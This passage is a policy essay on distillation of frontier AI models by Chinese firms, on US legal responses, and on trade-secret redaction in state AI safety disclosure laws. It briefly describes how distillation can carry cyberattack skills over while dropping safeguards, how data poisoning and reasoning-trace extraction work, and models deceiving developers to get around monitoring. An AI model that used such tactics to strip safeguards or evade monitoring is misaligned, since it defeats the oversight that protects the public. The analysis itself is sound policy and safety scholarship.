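CNAS infers mainly from the companies' behavior that distillation has a large effect. The companies are skilled, well funded and fiercely competitive, so running these campaigns for no benefit would be "a remarkable strategic error". CNAS also cites Chinese engineers who have said their industry relies on distillation, and notes that few companies in China sell expert-written training data.

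The companies' behavior suggests that distillation is worth more than it costs, but it may not cost much. At $15 per million tokens, the highest estimate for the campaigns Anthropic reported in February comes to about $6 million. A company that spends hundreds of millions on a model could sensibly pay that for a small improvement.

CNAS acknowledges that test scores can't settle the question. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming tests than on abstract puzzles, as one would expect if programming skill is easier to copy. But Chinese companies may simply have put more effort into programming because customers pay for it.

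According to Lambert, distillation can quickly improve a skill for which a developer has no training system of its own. It also helps companies that are short of chips, because the teacher's owner does the computing. But he doesn't think it is crucial to what Chinese laboratories can do, and he doubts its effect would be easy to measure as a number of months.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, says it is unknown how much distillation contributed to Chinese models. He notes that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than MiniMax did, yet makes some of China's strongest models. This argument is incomplete because Anthropic counted only the use it detected of its own models, and OpenAI had separately accused DeepSeek of extracting reasoning from OpenAI's models.

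In November 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened their defenses against distillation, Z.AI did not release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, as planned. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A new American rule restricting Z.AI's use of advanced chips in overseas data centers also took effect on November 19 and could push the release into 2027.

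Moonshot has started distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). If a distiller can switch to another company's models, a single company's defenses protect its own investment better than they protect the American lead in AI.

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The evidence fits their view better. The Z.AI delay suggests that losing access to a teacher model sets a developer back, but the report of it comes from one anonymous person and involves one model. Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same month.

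### Dangerous capabilities and safeguards

The main safety concern is that a student model might acquire its teacher's dangerous capabilities without the safeguards. Sokhansanj wrote in July that nobody knows whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities, or whether it passes on safeguards or removes them. No published experiment seems to have tested both questions in a model near the frontier.

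Distillation probably transfers some cyberattack skills. A hosted model may refuse to write an attack, but it will help a programmer find and fix security flaws, and that knowledge is also useful to attackers. The head of a cybersecurity company told CyberScoop that copying a model's behavior also copies its ability to analyze weaknesses. He sells defensive products, but his claim is plausible. Skills that appear only in answers the teacher refuses to give should be harder to copy.

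Z.AI's own model shows why the effect is hard to isolate. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the company's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Few outsiders could use Mythos Preview, so Z.AI probably learned little from it directly. The three security agencies say Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, which also has strong cyber abilities, but the company may have developed much of the skill by reinforcement learning.

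Many safeguards, such as filters and account monitoring, run on the provider's servers and aren't part of the model's answers, so they can't pass to a student. A student can learn to refuse harmful requests, but only if the distiller includes refusals in the training data, and a company distilling for programming skills has little reason to do so. Distillers can also choose which norms to copy. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to write "censorship-safe" answers to politically sensitive questions.

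Further training can weaken the student's existing safeguards. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that training a model on ordinary, harmless examples made it somewhat more willing to answer harmful requests. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a teacher can pass on traits, including harmful ones, through unrelated data such as lists of numbers. This happened only when teacher and student started from the same or a closely matched base model, so a Chinese model distilled from Claude probably wouldn't pick up Claude's values this way.

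Sokhansanj proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, study these questions and also test whether open-weight models that people can already download provide the same dangerous help. If they do, stopping distillation would prevent little additional harm.

### What current law covers

Copyright is a poor fit. A distiller doesn't copy the model's code, and copyright rarely covers the machine-made text that it does copy.

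A patent on a training method doesn't help much either, because a distiller trains on the resulting model's answers without using the method. American law lets the owner of a patented process sue over products made with it, even if they were made abroad. But the Federal Circuit held in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) that this right covers physical goods and not information, so it probably wouldn't cover a model's answers. Sokhansanj notes that the leading laboratories haven't claimed that distillation infringes their patents.

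Trade secret law offers a better argument, based on *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife keeps a database of life insurance premiums and lets anyone look up individual quotes on a public website. A rival used a program to request millions of them. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Atlanta ruled that taking enough quotes to reproduce a large part of the database could be misappropriation, even though each quote was public. In 2024 it upheld a judgment against the rival.

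A laboratory could argue that 16 million exchanges are likewise different from one, but every insurance quote was an entry in the secret database, so someone who collected enough quotes had the secret itself. Someone who collects Claude's answers gets a sample of behavior that Anthropic sells to its customers, not the weights or the training method, and the law generally allows people to study a product they have lawfully obtained. Sokhansanj therefore thinks a trade secret claim over distillation as the laboratories describe it is very unlikely to succeed.

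Hidden reasoning traces could support a stronger claim because companies deliberately conceal them. Sokhansanj agreed that obtaining full traces would change the analysis but saw no evidence that distillers had done so. But Google has reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract reasoning, and the three security agencies also list reasoning extraction among the Chinese companies' tactics. It is unclear whether the distillers got the real traces, because a model asked for its reasoning can write out convincing steps that may differ from its hidden reasoning.

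Breach of contract is the easiest violation to establish. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's are similar. But these terms have the same weaknesses that Henderson and Lemley found in model licenses, since federal copyright law may override them and they don't bind a developer who downloads answers that someone else has published. Once a Chinese company releases a distilled model, others can learn from that model without using the American one.

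American companies may also be reluctant to test these terms in court, because many of them distill other companies' models themselves. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some degree and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". For now, the terms are most useful as grounds for closing an account.

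The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, applies to some cases of distillation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to search a license plate database. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the Act because he had permission to use the database, even though the search broke his department's rules. By the same reasoning, a paying customer who uses Claude's answers to train a rival model has probably broken a contract but not the Act.

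The Act may apply differently once a company has shut someone out. In 2016 the federal appeals court for the western states held that Power Ventures, a social media company, violated the Act by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook sent it a warning letter and blocked its IP addresses. Sokhansanj cites a more recent case, *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used others' credentials to get protected records from a public website. A distiller who returns under a false identity after Anthropic has banned them is in a similar position.

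The anti-hacking law therefore punishes deception about access, not distillation itself. That is a sensible limit, because the law doesn't affect researchers who use their own names. But as with stolen trade secrets, the law can be enforced only if a court can reach the defendant.

### What Washington has done

American officials proposed many measures against distillation in 2026 but adopted few of them.

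| Measure | What it does | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House memorandum, April | Describes industrial-scale distillation campaigns by foreign companies and promises to help American companies defend themselves | Issued April 23 |
| Entity List, June | Would require a license for American exports to DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies | A government panel approved it, but the administration held off |
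| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Would publicly list companies that extract model capabilities and allow sanctions on them | Passed a House committee unanimously in April; still pending in mid-November |
| AI Cyber Defense Act, October | Would have NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Proposed |
| House committees' report, November | Recommends sharing information about threats and imposing costs on illicit extraction | Recommendations only |

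*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration delayed the Entity List decision to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 for helping China's military, not for distillation. The listing makes it harder for Zhipu to buy American chips, but it didn't stop the company from querying American models.

The main criticism of H.R. 8283 is that it relies too heavily on violations of terms of service, which companies write themselves and can change at any time. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, also describes concern that the government could put a company on the public list because of an AI company's accusation, without independent proof. Critics want the bill to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, to require a public summary of the evidence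 for each accusation, and to protect open-source work and safety research. The advisory's list for DeepSeek is a good argument for publishing the evidence, since anyone can check its dates. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) argues in support of the bill that it would give the United States time to develop its models safely.

The October bill is milder. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack in a way that separates it from ordinary sharing among open-model developers, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). The definition would be useful even if companies ignored the rest of the guidance, because the other proposals need one too.

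As of early December, the government doesn't appear to have sanctioned any company for distillation. The sanctions it announced on October 19 (OFAC, *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations*, 2026) concerned the files that Linwei Ding took from Google (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). PAIPA requires a significant theft of trade secrets, so to use it against a distiller, the government would have to argue that a model's answers are trade secrets.

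On the same day, the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the computer systems of civilian federal agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The ban takes customers away from DeepSeek but doesn't restrict its access to American models. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry objected to the ban and the sanctions, and credited the success of its AI companies to long-term basic research and investment.

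In July talks in Chengdu, China, American officials warned that collecting outputs from leading models could amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against real theft but made no commitments. A narrower American complaint about false identities might have been harder to dismiss, since it wouldn't depend on whether anyone owns a model's outputs.

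### Should companies own their models' outputs?

Congress could give AI companies a new property right in what their models write. The argument for it is Arrow's point that people invest less in information that others can copy cheaply. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the October bill, told CyberScoop that rivals can stay six to twelve months behind American companies while spending 5 to 10% as much. His cosponsor, George Whitesides, said that every month rivals are kept from copying American progress gives the United States another month to build safeguards.

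Both arguments have some force, but American companies have kept raising their spending on new models while rivals distilled them, so they don't obviously lack an incentive to invest. A longer lead improves safety only if the leader uses the extra time for safety, as the race models assume. The right would also be hard to enforce against the companies it targets, because a Chinese developer willing to use thousands of fake accounts is unlikely to respect it.

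A property right against distillation would mostly burden lawful developers, because they would respect it. Makers of open models routinely distill, as the Allen Institute for AI did for Olmo 3. Kratsios, who accused Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic, also said that legitimate distillation is vital to open models. The right would let an AI company charge for distillation or forbid it. The company could enforce the right even against people who never accepted its terms, including someone who trained on a web page without knowing that a model had written part of it.

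A property right in model outputs could also hurt safety research. Developers often build filters and tests from examples that a stronger model has written or labeled. The first Llama Guard license showed that an owner may forbid this, and a property right would extend that power to every model's outputs. The right would also be lopsided, because it would protect text generated by AI companies' models while many authors are still suing those companies for training on their books and articles without permission.

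Sokhansanj instead proposes helping companies act together against fraudulent access. Laboratories could tell one another which accounts and resellers they have caught, if the government assured them that this wouldn't violate antitrust law. The existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information might provide a model, but when he wrote, Congress had extended it only through September 30, 2026. This would make fraudulent access more expensive without restricting anyone who uses a model under their own name, though it wouldn't stop a patient distiller.

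The three agencies recommended a technical version of the same idea, which is to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers. This would spare most customers the loss of quality that Allouah and colleagues measured. But it depends on identifying the right accounts, and a researcher who sends thousands of similar questions to test a model's safety could look much like a distiller. If the company quietly gave that researcher altered answers, the test results would be wrong, and neither the researcher nor the public would know.

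## Trade secrecy and laws that require safety disclosure

Trade secrecy also covers what a developer learns about the safety of its own models. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, notes that the legal definition of a trade secret is broad enough to include testing procedures and even the fact that a developer has reached a certain capability. A company that finds a better way to test for cyberattack skills, or discovers that a common safeguard doesn't work, can usually keep the finding secret.

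Suppose five developers' models share a hidden flaw, and each developer has an independent 20% chance of finding it. If they all keep their findings secret, on average one developer fixes its model. If any developer that finds the flaw tells the others, all five have a 67% chance of fixing it, and an average of 3.4 models are fixed.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large developers publish some of this information. All three let developers black out their trade secrets.

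### Who may redact, and who can object

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When these companies release a model, they must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators.

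The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, signed in March 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copied most of this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard.

The redaction clauses are almost identical. A developer may make redactions "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full version for five years.

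| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Who has a right to see the full framework | No outsider | No outsider | An auditor hired by the developer |
| Formal way to contest a redaction | None | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
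| First annual summary of incidents due | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

An attorney general could still sue, arguing that a document with needless redactions doesn't comply with the law, and could use the lawsuit to get the full version. But the state would first have to suspect a problem based only on the developer's description of the missing text.

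Illinois comes closest to an outside check. The auditor must have access to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, and reviews compliance with the whole section, including the redaction clause. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer also redacts the auditor's report before publishing it and sending it to the state. An auditor who thinks the developer has hidden too much can say so in the report, but the developer decides, at least at first, how much of that criticism officials can read.

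Hattingh's September 2025 criticism addressed drafts of these laws and a similar bill in Michigan. Those drafts let the attorney general request the unredacted framework in each of these states except California. The final laws give officials less access. According to Alston & Bird, an earlier version of New York's law would have required developers to send redacted safety protocols to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The final version doesn't, although a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules that require developers to submit their frameworks. New York also dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

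Illinois kept its audits and made the auditor more independent. Neither the auditor nor the company it audits may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers also added the security rules for proprietary information after Anthropic and others raised concerns. None of the three states adopted Hattingh's main proposals, a public-interest limit on redactions and a procedure for contesting them.

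### Incident reports

Incident reports are even less likely to reach other developers. All three states exempt them from public records laws and publish only an annual summary that combines and anonymizes the reports and omits trade secrets. A developer whose model has the same flaw as a rival's could wait a year for a summary that may be too vague to help. Officials can share the reports with other parts of government, but the laws provide no way to share them with other companies.

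The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a developer that loses its weights to a foreign intelligence service doesn't have to report the theft itself. The 2023 break-in at OpenAI wouldn't have qualified either. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

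### The European rules

The EU AI Act gives regulators more access than the American state laws do. Companies that make general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone working for them to protect the trade secrets they receive, including source code. Officials may ask only for data they strictly need.

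The Commission's 2025 code of practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, goes further for the most capable models. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, redacted only where national security law requires it. They publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. They must also report the theft of a model's weights within five days, even if no one is hurt.

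The European approach makes it easier for a regulator to catch a developer that hides a bad result. It does less to spread safety methods, because officials who learn of a better test from one company generally can't tell another. EU law on access to documents does allow disclosure of commercially confidential information when there is an overriding public interest, but a person must request the document and show that such an interest exists. This exception resembles the limit Hattingh wants in American law.

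### When disclosure takes property

The Constitution also limits American states. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) their test data to register a product. From 1972 to 1978, the law promised to keep that data confidential if the maker marked it as secret.

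The Court ruled that the government could owe Monsanto compensation for disclosing data from those years or using it to approve competitors' products. Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that this data would stay secret. It had no such expectation for data it submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978, because it knew the new terms. The Court left the statute in place, since Monsanto could seek payment through arbitration.

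*AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) reports that only one court has struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report their products' ingredients and let the state publish them if doing so could reduce public health risks. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down the law, which offered the companies no compensation.

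The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought publication was automatically a taking because it destroys a secret's whole value. The other thought that rule applied only to land, and found that the law failed a different test, which weighs the loss of value, the company's expectations and the character of the government's action. Because they disagreed, the case is a poor guide to how a court would treat an AI disclosure law.

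Redaction protects the new state laws from this argument, since a developer that can black out a secret hasn't been forced to reveal it. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls it a safety valve. Hattingh worries that if states now let AI companies redact whatever they consider a trade secret, the companies could later argue that they had come to rely on being able to do so. The court in *Philip Morris* found an expectation of secrecy without any explicit promise, simply because governments had long left tobacco recipes alone.

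This risk is real, but *Monsanto* suggests it is limited. The strongest claims would probably concern incident reports and risk summaries that companies submitted while the law exempted those documents from public records requests. A legislature would be in a much stronger legal position if it changed the rules for future reports than if it published the old ones. AI models also go out of date quickly, so a few years after a change in the law, most of the secrets that matter would have been developed under the new rules.

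### xAI's lawsuit

The first major test involves training data instead of safety. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data covering 12 topics, including its sources and size and whether it contains personal information. The law applies to models released since 2022 and has no redaction clause. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, claiming that the law takes its trade secrets, compels speech and is too vague. In requesting an injunction, the company argued that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" (Law360, *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*).

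On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes his order in detail. He agreed that xAI could sue because it faced a credible threat of enforcement. But to win on trade secrets, xAI had to identify its secrets specifically enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field. It had argued that differences between companies' datasets matter competitively, but had not alleged that its own datasets were unusual. Bernal accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026), so a better-documented claim might succeed.

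xAI came closer on free speech. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, which the government can regulate if the rule directly advances a substantial interest and isn't broader than necessary. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, which wasn't enough for an injunction.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on November 18. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court had not published a decision by November 28 and that the law remains in effect. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. *xAI v. Bonta* (Knight Institute, 2026) describes the institute's brief supporting the law, which argues that AI companies are gatekeepers of information about how their systems work.

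The trade secret claim looks weak because OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted their summaries. OpenAI's summary lists only broad sources, such as public material and data from partners. If California accepts summaries that vague, the law puts few trade secrets at risk, but outsiders will learn little from it.

The speech claim matters more for safety laws, because letting companies redact trade secrets doesn't help a state if a court rules that the state can't make them publish a safety framework at all. Sokhansanj warns that xAI's arguments, if accepted, would call into question SB 53, the RAISE Act, and many disclosure rules outside AI.

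### The case for secrecy, and how to limit it

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. Musser points out that secrecy is often their only legal protection. Small disclosures can also help attackers. Someone who knows where a company collects its data could plant manipulated text there to change how the next model behaves, a tactic known as data poisoning. Filters and test questions also become less useful once they are public.

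These are strong arguments against publishing everything, but most of them don't apply to showing the same material to a regulator or auditor who must keep it confidential. The information remains a trade secret, and rivals and attackers don't see it unless it leaks. Leaks are a real risk, as the theft of data from the AI supplier Mercor showed, but a government can reduce that risk by reading sensitive documents on the developer's premises. Illinois lets developers require auditors to do this.

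Hattingh's first proposal would bar a developer from redacting a trade secret if the public needs it to understand a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still remove information whose release would endanger public safety or national security. He would also have developers send their redactions to the attorney general and give reasons for them. If the state disagreed, the developer could respond and suggest another way to disclose the information.

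Federal law already provides similar procedures for hazardous chemicals, and members of the public can also petition for a review. Hattingh's procedure seems easier to adopt than his public-interest exception, because a state that only checks whether information is a trade secret doesn't have to publish genuine trade secrets.

Musser proposes four ways to reduce the legal risk:

- Lawmakers should stop treating disclosure as the default answer and consider performance standards or liability, which can work without revealing how a model was built.
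- Where they do require disclosure, they could make it a condition of a benefit, such as a license to operate, and avoid promising secrecy. Some scholars think this would unconstitutionally force companies to give up property in exchange for the license.
- They should let companies seek compensation through arbitration, which makes it less likely that a court would strike down the whole law.
- They should be ready to defend disclosure rules in court, including by arguing that states have more freedom to regulate property to protect public health.

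The compensation idea fits well with Hattingh's exception. A state could publish a valuable safety test and pay its owner, which is close to Arrow's remedy of paying for information and then giving it away. The state could probably afford a test, but a training method that also makes a model more capable could be extremely expensive, and publishing it would spread the capability too.

### What fracking disclosure changed

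Fracking offers some evidence of how often companies use a trade secret exemption. Companies pump water, sand and chemicals underground to release oil and gas, and from 2010 many American states began requiring them to disclose the chemicals, often through a website called FracFocus. In a 2015 analysis of more than 39,000 of these disclosures, the EPA found that companies had withheld 11% of the ingredient entries as confidential, and at least one ingredient in over 70% of the disclosures.

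Kate Konschnik and Archana Dayalu later examined forms filed through early 2015 and found that the share of withheld entries had risen to 16.5%. The share was about a quarter as high when companies listed all the chemicals in a well together, without linking each one to a commercial product. This suggests that the format of a disclosure can matter as much as the exemption. An AI law could similarly require companies to report a model's test results separately from the procedure that produced them, so that keeping the procedure secret isn't a reason to hide a bad result.

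Disclosure seems to have helped somewhat despite the gaps. In *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, Pietro Bonetti, Christian Leuz and Giovanna Michelon (2023) compared water quality before and after states adopted the rules. They found lower concentrations of salts associated with fracking, fewer spills and less use of hazardous chemicals, and they credited public pressure. States may have tightened other rules around the same time, so the exact effect is uncertain.

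The companies' fear of imitation was also justified. *Learning by Viewing?* (T. Robert Fetter, Andrew Steck and colleagues, 2018) used data from Pennsylvania that included the chemicals companies used before this information became public. After disclosure, companies' mixtures became more alike, and those that chose carefully whom to copy drilled more productive wells. The most productive companies, which others copied most, then experimented less.

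The public wants AI safety methods to be imitated, though the loss of experimentation is a reason to fund the research separately. Disclosures about training would spread capabilities in the same way. The environmental benefit is less likely to carry over to AI, because scientists can measure salt in a river without the drilling company's help, while outsiders are much less able to check whether an AI company's safety practices have improved.

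### What employees may tell outsiders

Much safety information leaves a company only if its employees are free to discuss it. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized, and the company released former employees from the agreements.

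SB 53 limits such contracts, but only for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with authority to investigate. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. Illinois adopted similar protections but did not shift the burden of proof in this way. New York's act has no such protections, so employees must rely on other laws.

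Neither California nor Illinois includes outside evaluators among the people employees may report to. Federal trade secret law has a similar gap. It protects people who confidentially disclose a secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but not those who tell an independent research group.

This gap became important in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts that month in "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks". OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

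The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an independent organization that tests AI models. He said talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated the dismissals was discouraging staff from openly disagreeing about safety.

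Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality policy while doing safety work in good faith. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling which secrets leave the company, even when they go to an evaluator it works with. But if Korbak's account is right, the company punished a researcher for how they handled a conversation that its own safety work required. Other researchers could reasonably respond by telling evaluators less.

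SB 53 would probably not protect the conversations with METR, though it could protect any qualifying concerns the researchers had raised with their managers. A legislature could close this gap by adding approved outside evaluators to the list of people employees may tell, provided the evaluators accept the same duty of confidentiality as Illinois's auditors.
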